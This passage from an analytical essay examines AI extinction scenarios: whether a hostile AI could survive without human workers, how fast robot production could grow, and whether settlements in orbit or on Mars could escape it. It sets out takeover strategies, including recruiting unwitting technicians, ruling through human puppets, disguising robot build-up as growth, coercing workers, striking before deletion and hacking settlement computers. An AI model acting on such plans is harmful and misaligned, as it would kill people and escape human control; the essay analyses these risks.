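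It is even weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do. The novices followed procedures that scientists already knew, while the fast scenarios depend on inventing something new. The models could also only advise people who had little practice with the equipment, whereas a hostile AI could hire experienced technicians, give each a small, innocent-looking part of the work, and watch for mistakes through cameras.

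The trial is more relevant to an AI that has just escaped from its developer and has no machines of its own. Good written advice didn't make most beginners competent in the laboratory within a few weeks, so such an AI would have to find skilled people who would work for it without asking too many questions, or wait for robots that could do the work.

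## Whether an AI could keep running without people

Even if an AI found people to build its weapon, it would need far more people to keep it running after the attack. Workers run the power stations, mend the cables and make the chips it depends on. In a post about Yudkowsky's scenario, in which everyone drops dead within the same second, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that such a strike would probably destroy the AI too in a society like today's.

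One of RAND's four requirements for extinction is that the AI can run without human maintainers. An AI that can do this is self-sufficient. Cotra, whose figures Karnofsky used and who now works at METR, defines self-sufficiency more strictly in a 2026 essay. Under her definition, if every human died, the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, which would require mining, building and inventing as well as repairing. An AI that didn't meet her definition could still survive for decades.

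### What a data centre would lose first

The table gives rough estimates of how long a data centre's supplies would last if everyone died at once and no robots took over. Only the estimate for chip lifetime comes from AI Impacts.

| Need | What goes wrong | Time unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Public electricity grid | Power stations run out of fuel, or shut down after faults that nobody clears | Hours to days; perhaps months near a hydroelectric dam |
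| Backup power | Batteries drain and generators burn their diesel | Minutes for batteries, one to four days for generators |
| Cooling | Pumps fail, pipes leak and filters clog | Minutes without power, weeks or months with it |
| Spare parts | Nobody fits them | Useless from the first day |
| Existing chips | They wear out | 5–7 years each |
| New chips | Mines, chemical plants and chip factories stop | Production ends within days |

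The AI could extend some of these times by taking over the grid's control rooms and cutting off every customer except its data centres, so that a single dam might supply them all. But without robots it couldn't replace a burnt-out transformer, and it would probably lose power long before its chips wore out.

Chips would be the hardest part to replace. AI Impacts points out that only a few companies can do each step of making the most advanced ones. These companies are scattered around the world, and much of what they know exists only in their engineers' heads. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robots and self-driving cars, imagines everyone in the chip industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

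### Waiting until robots can do the work

The simplest reply is that an AI that still needed people would wait to kill them. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they expect an AI to use human power stations, laboratories and factories until it has built something better, so it wouldn't need to start a supply chain from nothing.

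Alexey Turchin, who also proposed islands as refuges, describes how this might work in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. Many people doubt that molecular machines or a superintelligence are possible, so he assumes neither and sets out three stages:

1. An AI takes power in one country and rules through human puppets.
2. Robots there build more robots, until the robot economy is about as large as the whole world's.
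3. The AI attacks the other countries and kills most people, then uses machines to find the rest.

Turchin guesses that the second stage might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The AI would be most exposed during that year. An economy of that size would be hard to hide, other countries could bomb it, and rival AIs could use the pause to take over countries of their own.

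AI Impacts thinks that testing would expose an AI as well. To be confident of surviving, the AI would have to try out every skill in its supply chain, and people could notice it making chips far more easily than they could detect it lying about its goals. Lee doubts that anyone could build a secret robot army. He notes, in a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, that a large factory needs a permit and that officials want to meet whoever runs it. Skilled workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. Building on a deserted island would first require a port and an airport.

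These are good objections to a secret build-up, but the AI may not need secrecy. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as fast as they can, because it would be cheaper and quicker. People would then openly build the robots and test them at full scale. In *AI 2027*, two governments approve the robot factories, and everyone can see the preparation but it looks like economic growth.

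Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never arrives. To be left with a complete economy after a strike, the AI would therefore have to wait until the 2030s on Cotra's view and probably until the 2070s on Lee's, however quickly it could then kill everyone.

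Cotra also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the last human workers are essential. The AI might not be sure either. It could close a factory to people for a month and see what broke, but it couldn't test the whole world economy that way without removing everyone.

### Keeping some of the workers

An AI that didn't want to wait could spare the people it needed, or force them to work. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. If an AI killed everyone except 50 million workers, 99.4% of humanity would die, but the species would survive.

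Lee thinks an AI could in theory run such a society at least a decade before robots could replace everyone. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. He doubts they would put up with it. He also thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them, because the jobs that machines can't finish are spread around the world. For example, a robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but a person would have to be there to do the other 1%.

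Cotra thinks the number of people AI depends on could eventually fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work. A small group of prisoners or willing helpers would then be enough. She therefore wants researchers to work out the number and track it as it falls. Nobody has done this yet, so both estimates are little more than informed guesses.

AI Impacts objects that persuading or enslaving everyone with an essential skill would be much harder than winning over a few chosen people. The workers would also need farmers, doctors and probably their families, and after a massacre many workers would have the motive and opportunity for sabotage. An AI with enough control to prevent that might see little reason to kill everyone else yet. If it did, most people could die early, but the AI would have to delay extinction until robots replaced the last worker. Sable's slow epidemic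 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows this pattern.

### Saving only a small core of hardware

One commenter argued that the AI Impacts post exaggerates the difficulties because it never considers how an AI might solve them, but agreed that an AI would need people for at least some time. An obvious partial solution is for the AI to preserve very little of itself.

In the book, Sable's hidden copy runs on 2,000 processors. If each used about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, together they would need 3 megawatts, which a small hydroelectric plant can supply. If each processor lasted six years, the AI would use 10,000 in 30 years. Sable's makers alone had 200,000, so abandoned data centres would hold plenty of spares if unused chips kept well.

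Without people, the AI would be short of physical labor. Robots would have to fetch and install the chips, maintain the dam and repair one another. That might take hundreds or thousands of robots, far fewer than a world economy needs, but they would have to be more capable and durable than today's. Computers in orbit would have steady sunlight but would be even harder to repair.

Of the replies in which the AI survives, this one lets it strike earliest without keeping any workers alive. But the AI would then have only a few thousand robots and one power station. It would have to rebuild a chip industry before its spare parts ran out, and it would have few machines to send after survivors. People on an island that the first attack missed might be safe for years, and anyone who found the dam could destroy the AI with explosives.

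### An AI that doesn't mind dying

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible, since some people commit murder and then suicide. But it adds that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources and kill people.

An AI indifferent to its own survival would need no robots and no years of preparation, so it could strike as soon as it had a weapon. Killing everyone would be harder, though, because its power would fail within days or weeks of the attack. Anyone the attack missed would outlive it, unless it had already started something that would keep killing without it, such as the release of the warming gases that RAND studied.

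An AI with long-term goals might take the same gamble if people were about to delete it, even if it had only a small chance of keeping a dam and a few racks of chips running.

### How many robots exist today

How long an AI would have to wait before it could keep running without people depends partly on how fast people, and later robots, can build robots. Humanoid robots are the most relevant because they could use equipment designed for people.

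Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of 2026. One research firm counted 19,100 worldwide and another more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. By the end of September the year's total had passed 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). Chinese officials expected the country to make more than 100,000 in 2026, according to *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* in the Global Times, a state newspaper.

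Few of these robots do work that would keep an AI running. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* puts more than 60% of the first half's shipments in entertainment, research and training-data production. Another 19% went to service and guidance, which leaves at most about a fifth for factories, warehouses and everything else. IT之家 reports that most projects in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

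Forecasts of humanoid robot sales in 2030 are also far below the hundreds of millions of robots an AI might need. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) cites a projection of 500,000 that year, and 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台* cites one of more than 750,000. These are forecasts of customer demand, which would be much higher if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work.

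### What a doubling time means

The doubling time is how long something takes to become twice as large. It describes a trend only if the doublings continue. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company, took two weeks to go from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th. If it makes another 5,000 in the next two weeks, its total will rise by only 50%.

Suppose that the world makes humanoid robots at a rate of 50,000 a year, a total that The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* expected 2026 to exceed. If output doubles every *d* years, the number built after *n* doubling periods is

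50,000 × d × (2ⁿ − 1).

With a doubling time of one year, factories make 50,000 robots in the first year, 100,000 in the second and 200,000 in the third. After 12 years they have made about 205 million, and after 13 years about 410 million. A workforce of 300 million, nearly twice the size of the American one, would take the following times:

| Output doubles every | Time to build 300 million robots |
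|---|---|
| Year | About 12½ years |
| Six months | Nearly 7 years |
| Three months | Just over 3½ years |
| Three weeks | About a year |
| Week | About 4 months |

The disagreement over today's figures makes little difference here. Starting from 100,000 humanoids a year instead of 50,000 removes one doubling, which shortens the time by a year in the first row and three months in the third. Turchin's guess of one year for the second stage looks very optimistic for the AI. Starting from today's output, production would have to double about every three weeks to reach 300 million humanoids within that year, although the AI could also use other kinds of machine.

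The table assumes that robots never wear out. Lee worries about a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. If every robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, about one in 75 of those ever built would be working at any time. The AI would need six more doublings to make up the difference, or six more years if output doubles every year.

### Factories and gears

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that output of humanoid robots has recently doubled every six months. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Output of four-legged robots has doubled every ten months, and output of industrial arms about every eight years.

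They think that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, output could plausibly reach 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but that more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Going from 50,000 in 2026 to 7.5 million would require about seven doublings in four years, or one every seven months. Growth like that has precedents. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

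Denain and Rivière identify two limits on humanoid robot production. The first is the supply of reducers, precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If every other industry went without them, the world would make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think a surge in demand could increase the supply 10 to 30 times by 2030, because reducers are much easier to make than chips.

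New factories take longer to set up. The fastest take six to nine months in China, and two years or more is normal in the West, although converting a car plant can take under a year. If a factory takes six months to build, output can double every three months only if three factories are under construction for every one in operation. Human builders could hardly keep that up for 14 doublings. Robots might, but Denain and Rivière's estimates mostly leave out robots that build robots and help from a superintelligent manager, so they are a reasonable guide only to the first few years.

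### An economy that copies itself

Robots also need steel, electricity and chips, so a robot workforce can't grow for long unless the rest of industry grows with it. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast they could grow together in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumed that AI could do all human cognitive work and control robots, but that nobody invented anything new. He found that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in somewhat less than two years after allowing for construction time.

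This growth is so much faster than today's because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Out of every 100 units of output, 20 are left for investment. If 15 of those replace worn-out equipment (an invented figure), only five expand the economy. An economy with no consumers could put 85 into expansion, 17 times as much. Doing this today would be pointless because nobody would be available to work in the extra factories, but robots could do that work. Robots and their chips make up so little of the total that even a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth.

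Growth would be much slower at first. Binder expects total output to take several years to double after suitable AI arrives, and electricity generation to take about four. He also thinks factories might hire more people during the boom. An AI that killed everyone then would lose its human workers when they were most useful, so it would have a strong reason to wait a few more years.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought reached a similar figure in "The Industrial Explosion" (2025). They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories copy themselves about once a year, and finally tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson discusses the case for weekly doublings with the philosopher William MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*. The fastest growth would come in the third phase, so it depends on the molecular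 machines that chemists still dispute.

Lee is closer to these estimates than his 50-year median suggests. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all the abilities of a human worker to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable ones. If production starts at 50,000 a year, that means a doubling roughly every 11 to 17 months. He disagrees with Cotra and Binder mainly about when that first robot will exist.

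### Hands, know-how and the last few tasks

Lee doubts that today's robot bodies are good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals after a cut, while robots that can dance still struggle to pick things up without crushing them. Binder replies that amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-fingered hooks, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. Those examples show that a clever controller can do a lot with a crude hand, but not that the hand would last for years without a human mechanic.

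Cotra gives two answers to the problem of unwritten knowledge in chip factories. Companies will train AI on those jobs because chips are scarce and valuable, and a more capable AI could learn an unfamiliar job by reading and by trial and error. Trial and error would be riskier for an AI that had already killed the experts, since it would have to make its mistakes on machines it couldn't yet replace.

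Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's tables, so even much higher mining costs would make little difference. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar and nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. An AI that didn't care about the climate could burn coal and gas instead, which is one way industrial expansion could kill people.

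Laws could also slow the build-up. A reader of Understanding AI suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers, so that AI would still need people. Another reader proposed allowing these robots only if a person on site controlled them. The first replied that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity more easily than they could find a hidden internet connection. Binder expects any ban to fail because a country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours.

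Some tasks may take a long time to automate. Binder argues that this would hardly matter at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. But this argument assumes that the people are alive. If an AI killed them while it still needed people for one essential task in 20, production would stop once stocks ran out.

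## Whether people in orbit, on the Moon or on Mars would outlive an attack on Earth

People in space depend on workers on Earth as completely as data centres do. Those workers produce the crews' food, launch their cargo ships and operate much of their equipment. An attack that killed everyone on Earth would leave the people in orbit to live on what they already had, even if the AI did not target them.

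### The ten people in orbit

On 2 December 2026, seven people were living on the International Space Station (ISS), according to NASA's *Tons of New Science and Supplies Unpacked and Activated Aboard Station* (2026). Three more were on China's Tiangong station, one of them halfway through a year-long stay, according to Xinhua's *Shenzhou-23, Shenzhou-24 astronauts complete in-orbit handover* (2026). Apart from anyone on a short flight, these ten were the only people in space, about one in every 820 million people. The number changes as crews rotate. The ISS held only three people for about a month at the start of the year, and eleven in early October, just before four of them left.

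The ISS and Tiangong both rely on cargo ships. Two ships brought the ISS nearly nine tons of supplies and experiments within a week, and ground controllers attached one of them by operating the station's robotic arm remotely. Public figures for the ISS's reserves are old. GBH's *Russian rocket poised for crucial supply run to space station* (2015) gives the normal reserve as six months of supplies, though failed deliveries had cut that to about four. Lindsay and Boyd (2016), in *how often do you get supplies (food) from earth*, put the food reserve at nine months. Tiangong receives a cargo ship about every eight months, according to China in Space's *Tianzhou-10 Cargo Spacecraft Rolls out Ahead of Tiangong Resupply*. Either crew could therefore probably last several months without a delivery, and perhaps a year.

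A smaller crew could last longer. Six months of supplies for seven people would keep three people alive for 14 months, or one person for three and a half years, if nothing broke. Station managers have never planned to test how long a crew could last. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the ISS partners agreed that a crew should leave if food, water or air fell below 30 days' supply, according to *Weight Watchers*, a Space.com article. The ISS also needs regular pushes to stay in orbit, because the thin air at its height slows it down.

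Each crew normally has a docked spacecraft that can take it home, but not always. In November 2025, DW reports, one Tiangong crew had to return in the only flightworthy spacecraft, leaving the next crew with no way home until China launched a replacement early. Landing would also be harder with nobody on the ground to help. When an astronaut fell ill in January 2026, NASA brought four people back early and they spent their first night in hospital, according to NDTV's *4 Astronauts Reach International Space Station To Replace NASA Crew*. After an attack, a crew weakened by months of weightlessness would have to climb out of the capsule unaided, and might then catch whatever disease had killed everyone else.

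An AI that killed everyone on Earth in December 2026 would therefore not need to attack the space stations to cause human extinction. The crews would probably die within a year or two if they stayed in orbit. If they landed safely, some might live for decades, but ten people would be too few to rebuild the species.

### Plans for the Moon and Mars

Nobody lives on the Moon or Mars. NASA aims to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 and China plans to do so by 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Pakistani, 2 Chinese astronauts return to Earth after China's first space mission* (2026). NASA's next crewed mission, Artemis III, will only practise docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit. NASA plans the landing for Artemis IV, according to its *Artemis III Crew Inspects Orion* (2026).

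Some companies have longer-term plans. *Технологии орбитальной станции Haven переносят на Луну* (2026) describes how Vast, an American company that builds space stations, set up a lunar division in September 2026 and proposed a base in three stages. Vast would first deliver basic equipment, then build living quarters, and finally add what people need for long stays. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, wrote in February 2026 that the company had shifted its focus from Mars to a "self-growing city" on the Moon. He thought this might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for a city on Mars.

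The number of people in orbit may not grow much by 2030. Adnkronos' *Accordo tra ESA e Vast per il futuro delle stazioni spaziali commerciali* (2026) reports that the ISS partners plan to retire the station at the end of 2030, and that Vast intends to launch its first small station, Haven-1, in 2027. If an attack came in mid-2030, as in *AI 2027*, there would probably be a few dozen people at most beyond the Earth, all on temporary postings.

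### What a settlement would have to make for itself

A self-sufficient settlement is one that could survive indefinitely if ships from Earth stopped arriving. Musk uses much the same test. A town of 50,000 people on Mars would not be self-sufficient if it imported even one thing it couldn't live without.

Air and water seem the easiest needs to meet, because Mars has ice and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, from which machines can extract oxygen. NASA's MOXIE experiment made 122 grams of oxygen this way on Mars between 2021 and 2023. A person uses about 840 grams a day, so that would last one person about three and a half hours. A settlement would need much larger machines that ran for decades.

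Recycling stretches a supply but doesn't make it endless. If a stock of water would last *D* days without recycling, and the crew recovers a share *r* of what it uses, the stock lasts

D / (1 − r)

days. NASA announced in 2023 that the ISS could recover 98% of its water, which makes a stock last 50 times as long. A hundred days' worth would then last nearly 14 years. But if the recycling machine broke beyond repair, the settlers would be back to whatever remained of the original hundred days.

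Food is harder to provide because the settlers would need to grow a complete diet in sealed buildings. In the Biosphere 2 experiment in Arizona, eight people lived in a sealed greenhouse complex from 1991 to 1993. They grew most of their own food but lost a lot of weight. Over 16 months the oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to about 14%, partly because of unforeseen reactions in the soil and concrete, and people outside had to pump more in. A Mars settlement that had lost contact with Earth would have to solve such a problem itself.

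Medicines and electronics would probably be the last things settlers learned to make. Dried food for one person weighs over 200 kilograms a year, so growing food locally would save a great deal on transport. Drugs and control chips weigh very little and need complicated factories, so settlers would have good reason to keep buying them from Earth. A settlement could therefore grow large and prosperous while still depending on Earth for both. Its older machines could run on much simpler chips than an AI needs, but settlers would still have to make those chips eventually.

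NASA's *Station Science Top News* (2025) describes resupplying air, water, food and clothing as impractical for missions to the Moon and beyond. It lists ways to reduce the need, including better recycling, a way to wash clothes and 3D printers for spare parts. These would help a small outpost last longer between deliveries, but they are far from an industry that could make replacement printers.

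Estimates of how many settlers this would take differ enormously. The engineer Jean-Marc Salotti calculated in 2020 that 110 people could survive on Mars without help, by comparing the hours of work needed to produce everything essential with the hours settlers had available. In a 2017 paper, Musk estimated that a self-sustaining city would need about a million people. Salotti assumed that settlers would live simply and share tools and buildings efficiently, while Musk imagined a full industrial base. A population in the thousands, among the larger minimums biologists propose, might have enough genetic diversity but too few engineers, doctors and chemists for a modern economy.

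A settlement that depended on supplies from Earth would eventually die out after an attack on Earth, even if the AI left it alone. Flights to Mars are practical only about every 26 months, so a Mars town would have to store more than two years' supplies of anything it imported. If it could make everything except one type of air filter, the settlers might ration the filters, crowd into fewer buildings and last five years instead of two. In that case, an attack that killed everyone on Earth in a day would lead to human extinction five years later, or sooner if the AI also attacked Mars.

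### Mars as insurance

Supporters of space settlement usually present it as insurance against disasters on Earth. The philosopher Anders Sandberg defends this argument in *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog. He was responding to a leading article in *The Economist* that had called Elon Musk's fears misplaced. The magazine argued that diseases and wars wouldn't kill everyone. It also mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking, who counted a malevolent AI among the dangers of staying on one planet.

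Sandberg puts the yearly risk of human extinction from natural hazards at no more than about one in a million, and thinks human activity creates much larger risks. He argues that settling Mars would at least halve the total risk to humanity if Earth and Mars each faced the same yearly risk. That claim is cautious if the disasters are independent, because a 1% yearly chance of losing everyone on each planet would mean only a 0.01% chance of losing everyone on both in the same year.

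That calculation fails for a disaster that can spread from one planet to the other. A hostile AI could build spacecraft and pursue the settlers. By contrast, an asteroid impact on Earth wouldn't affect Mars, and a nuclear war on Earth would probably stay there unless the settlers had joined it. During an epidemic, the long voyage would act as a quarantine.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, reportedly told Elon Musk at SpaceX around 2012 that a hostile AI would simply follow people to Mars. Published accounts differ on whether Musk had already seen Mars as protection from AI. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 article for *Vanity Fair*, Hassabis was replying to Musk, who had said that people needed a refuge on Mars in case AI turned on humanity. In a 2023 *New York Times* account, Hassabis brought up the danger himself, and Musk had no answer because he hadn't thought of it.

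Buterin argued in "My techno-optimism" (2023) that a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors, and that "even Mars may not be safe." He thought some communities would survive even the worst climate disaster, nuclear war or artificial pandemic, and would be able to rebuild.

### How much protection a settlement could give

The value of a settlement depends on what kind of disaster happens. Over some period, let *e* be the chance that a disaster confined to the Earth kills everyone there, and *m* the chance that an AI does so. Let *s* be the chance that the settlement can live without the Earth, and *f* the chance that the AI then reaches the settlers and kills them. If at most one of the two disasters happens, the risk of human extinction is

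e × (1 − s) + m × (1 − s × (1 − f)).

The table uses invented values of 1% for *e* and 10% for *m*:

| Case | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| No settlement | 11% |
| Settlement that needs shipments from Earth | 11% |
| Self-sufficient settlement, and the AI always reaches it | 10% |
| Self-sufficient settlement, and the AI reaches it nine times out of ten | 9% |
| Self-sufficient settlement, and the AI never reaches it | 0% |

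The first two rows are equal because the table leaves out time. A dependent settlement delays extinction without preventing it.

There are good reasons to think *f* would be high for an AI that had won control of the Earth. It would have the planet's whole industry, while the settlers would live behind walls that a small impact could breach. It might also have a motive to attack, since a settlement with enough industry to be independent might one day build a rival superintelligence. The AI could spare the settlers out of kindness, but then it would probably spare people on Earth too, because it's hard to imagine developers making an AI just safe enough to protect one group and not the other.

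A self-sufficient settlement would be more useful against an AI that struck while it still needed human workers, because the settlers would outlive it. Settlers might also survive for a long time if people on Earth died as a by-product of the AI's industrial expansion, because the AI would have no particular reason to hunt them until it expanded to Mars. Sandberg expects a malevolent AI to threaten both Earth and Mars, but says spreading out would give people more time to respond, especially once they had settled other parts of the Solar System.

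Spreading only through the Solar System wouldn't protect people from every natural danger either. The astronomer Milan Ćirković gives the example of a neutron star or black hole passing through the Solar System, which he considers very unlikely. People living around another star would escape both that danger and an AI that enclosed the sun, unless the AI sent machines after them.

### Whether settlements would create new dangers

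Some scholars think that space settlement would increase the risk of extinction. In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that people who spread through space would evolve into many species with different cultures, religions and political systems. They would fear one another, and no government could keep the peace across such distances. Torres was mainly concerned about the suffering this would cause, but groups that fear a surprise attack also have a reason to strike first.

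Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that Torres treats a town on Mars and a civilisation spread across galaxies as if they posed the same problem. Messages within the Solar System take minutes or hours, a delay he considers trivial. Between nearby stars they would take years or decades, and he thinks ancient empires coped with comparable delays. In his view, only delays of thousands of years or more would produce some of the effects that Torres describes. He also expects descendants who are no longer biological to lose much of the aggression that natural selection gave humans.

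His first objection is convincing for Mars, where settlers would remain human and in regular contact with the Earth for a long time. The second is more speculative. A group with no inherited aggression could still attack to get a rival's resources, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do. Ćirković also argues that an AI devoted to building spaceships would quickly defeat one devoted to making paperclips, so the future would contain more of the first kind. If he is right, the AIs that won such conflicts would be the ones best able to reach distant settlements.

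Ćirković's main case for space settlement concerns much longer periods. He cites a traditional estimate that asteroids have about a one in 100 million chance of causing human extinction in any given year, or one in a million over a century. Sandberg's upper estimate for all natural hazards is still only one in 10,000 per century. These risks matter if humanity hopes to last for hundreds of millions of years, but they hardly affect its chance of surviving the next hundred years.

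The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a broader case against space settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, so a technology that protects against a rare natural disaster might create a more likely human one. He also thinks dangerous technologies would be harder to restrain once people lived on several worlds. If the Earth's governments agreed to ban superintelligence, they would have to persuade or force every settlement to obey.

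Settling Mars could raise the chance of someone building a hostile AI, even if it only moved some of the people working on AI and didn't add to their number. Inspections would be more difficult, and rival worlds might race each other as rival countries do. This added danger would be small while settlers had to buy their AI chips from Earth, but it would grow if they learned to make their own. Complete economic independence could therefore make a settlement a better refuge but also harder to police. Settlers could reduce this tradeoff by making only the simple chips that keep their machines running.

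In the table's fourth case, the settlement reduces the risk of extinction from 11% to 9%. That benefit would disappear if the settlement also raised the chance of an AI disaster on Earth from 10% to about 12.2%. Nobody has good estimates of either effect, so it is still unclear whether settlement would make extinction by AI more or less likely.

### Refuges in space and on Earth

Sandberg acknowledges that a refuge on Earth would be much cheaper than a city on Mars, but he thinks Mars has some natural advantages. Travel by spaceship imposes a quarantine, the delay in communication limits the spread of dangerous information, and an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. He writes that a base on the Moon would have nearly the same advantages, and that settlements on asteroids could be more widely scattered and even move. He concludes that refuges in space are "not crazy" but may not be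 the best use of the money.

One reader answered that nothing could make the Earth less habitable than Mars already is. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, survivors on Earth would still have air to breathe and soil to farm. The warming gases that RAND studied might leave the Earth too hot for people, but engineers who could keep people alive in a town on Mars could probably do the same in a sealed town on Earth. Sandberg agreed that the technology would work in both places, and suggested that people might find it easier to develop it for space and then use it on Earth. Ćirković thinks that some protective measures, such as storing data and DNA, might work more efficiently in space.

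The same reader argued that anyone able to kill people in bunkers and submarines could easily kill settlers on Mars, because sending a few warheads there would not cost much more than using them on Earth. That probably understates the difficulty for a human government, but only slightly for an AI with a large space industry. A Mars city would be impossible to hide, because the AI would know its position and could see its heat. A small bunker on Earth might escape notice if nobody had recorded its location.

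Another reader suggested Antarctica as a test of whether settlement was realistic. It has breathable air and plenty of frozen water, and ships can reach it within days or weeks, yet no community there can support itself. That doesn't prove a self-sufficient town is impossible, since treaties restrict mining and few people want to live there, but it suggests that people won't build one unless they set out to. A government or company would have to pay for decades of work to produce things that would be cheaper to import, and finish before a hostile AI appeared.

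## How quickly an attack could reach people in space

An AI that controlled the Earth could attack people elsewhere by sending signals to the machines that keep them alive, or by sending a spacecraft. A signal reaches Mars within minutes, while a spacecraft usually takes most of a year and may have to wait two years to launch. The chances of survival for settlers on Mars would therefore depend heavily on whether the AI could get into their computers.

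Some parts of this timetable are much more certain than others. No AI, however intelligent, could change distances, planetary motions or the speed of light. The performance of engines, radio links and launchers is an engineering estimate, which a good enough designer might exceed. We can only guess whether an AI could break into a well-defended settlement, or would bother to chase people who had left.

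### Signals and ships

| Destination | Distance | One-way signal (physics) | Flight time (engineering) | Chances to leave (physics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | About 400 km | About a thousandth of a second | Minutes for a missile, hours for a ship that docks | Daily |
| Moon | About 384,000 km | 1.3 seconds | About three days | Frequent |
| Mars | 54.6–400.2 million km | 3–22 minutes | 6–12 months, occasionally 4 | Every 26 months |

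NASA's *Mars Relay Network* gives the distances to Mars, and *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, by McBrayer, Chai and Judd, gives the flight times. Distance provides almost no protection for people in low orbit. Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles launched from the ground, and China hit one in 2007 at about twice the height of the International Space Station.

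Travel to Mars is different because both planets keep moving. On the path that uses the least fuel, a ship coasts along half an ellipse that touches both planets' orbits. Mars is on average 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so the ellipse has an average radius 1.26 times that of the Earth's orbit. By Kepler's third law, a full orbit of that size takes 1.26 × √1.26, or about 1.41 years, so the half-orbit trip to Mars takes about 8½ months.

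The ship can leave only when Mars will be at the far end of the ellipse as it arrives. That alignment returns each time the Earth gains a full lap on Mars. The Earth goes round the Sun in 12 months and Mars in 22.6, so the wait is

1 / (1/12 − 1/22.6) ≈ 25.6 months.

### A Mars settlement after a takeover on Earth

The table shows how long after a takeover an attack could reach Mars. The last three rows assume that the AI already has a suitable rocket and the ship takes the fuel-efficient path.

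| How the attack arrives | Time after the takeover | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The hostile AI already runs the settlement's computers | None | Conjecture |
| A signal from Earth subverts the computers | 3–22 minutes, plus the time needed to break in | Physics for the delay, conjecture for the break-in |
| A ship leaves at once because a window is open | 8½ months | Physics |
| A ship waits an average time for a window | 21 months | Physics |
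| A ship has just missed a window | 34 months | Physics |

Once a hostile AI controlled their computers, the settlers would need to run their air supply by hand. If the machines merely stopped and each person had 100 cubic metres of air, carbon dioxide would become dangerous after about a week (an engineering estimate). Manual valves and pumps might therefore save them.

The present link to Mars is too slow to send a large AI there quickly. NASA reports that three orbiters together relayed about 3,200 megabits (400 megabytes) a day from the rovers between February and May 2026. At that rate, a one-terabyte AI would take nearly seven years to send. But settlers would want a much faster link. In 2024 a NASA spacecraft sent 25 megabits a second to Earth by laser from 226 million kilometres away. A link that fast from Earth to Mars could deliver a terabyte in under four days, and a small hostile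 program in far less time.

Such a program wouldn't need constant instructions either. NASA JPL's *Mars in a Minute* explains that controllers send Mars spacecraft simple to-do lists before the Sun interrupts communications for a few weeks.

### Stores, warning and the cut link

An attack ship on the most fuel-efficient path would follow the same schedule as a supply ship. If a settlement received a delivery in every launch window, the first attack ship could arrive when the next delivery was due. If the settlers had stores for six months beyond that date but couldn't feed themselves or repair their machines, the attack would shorten their lives by only six months. An AI would have little reason to send the ship unless it feared what they might do in that time. But an attack might end a self-sufficient settlement within a few years when it could otherwise have survived for centuries.

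The settlers would face a harder choice if a cargo ship was already on its way when the AI took over. The AI might control the ship, but turning it away could mean losing two years of supplies.

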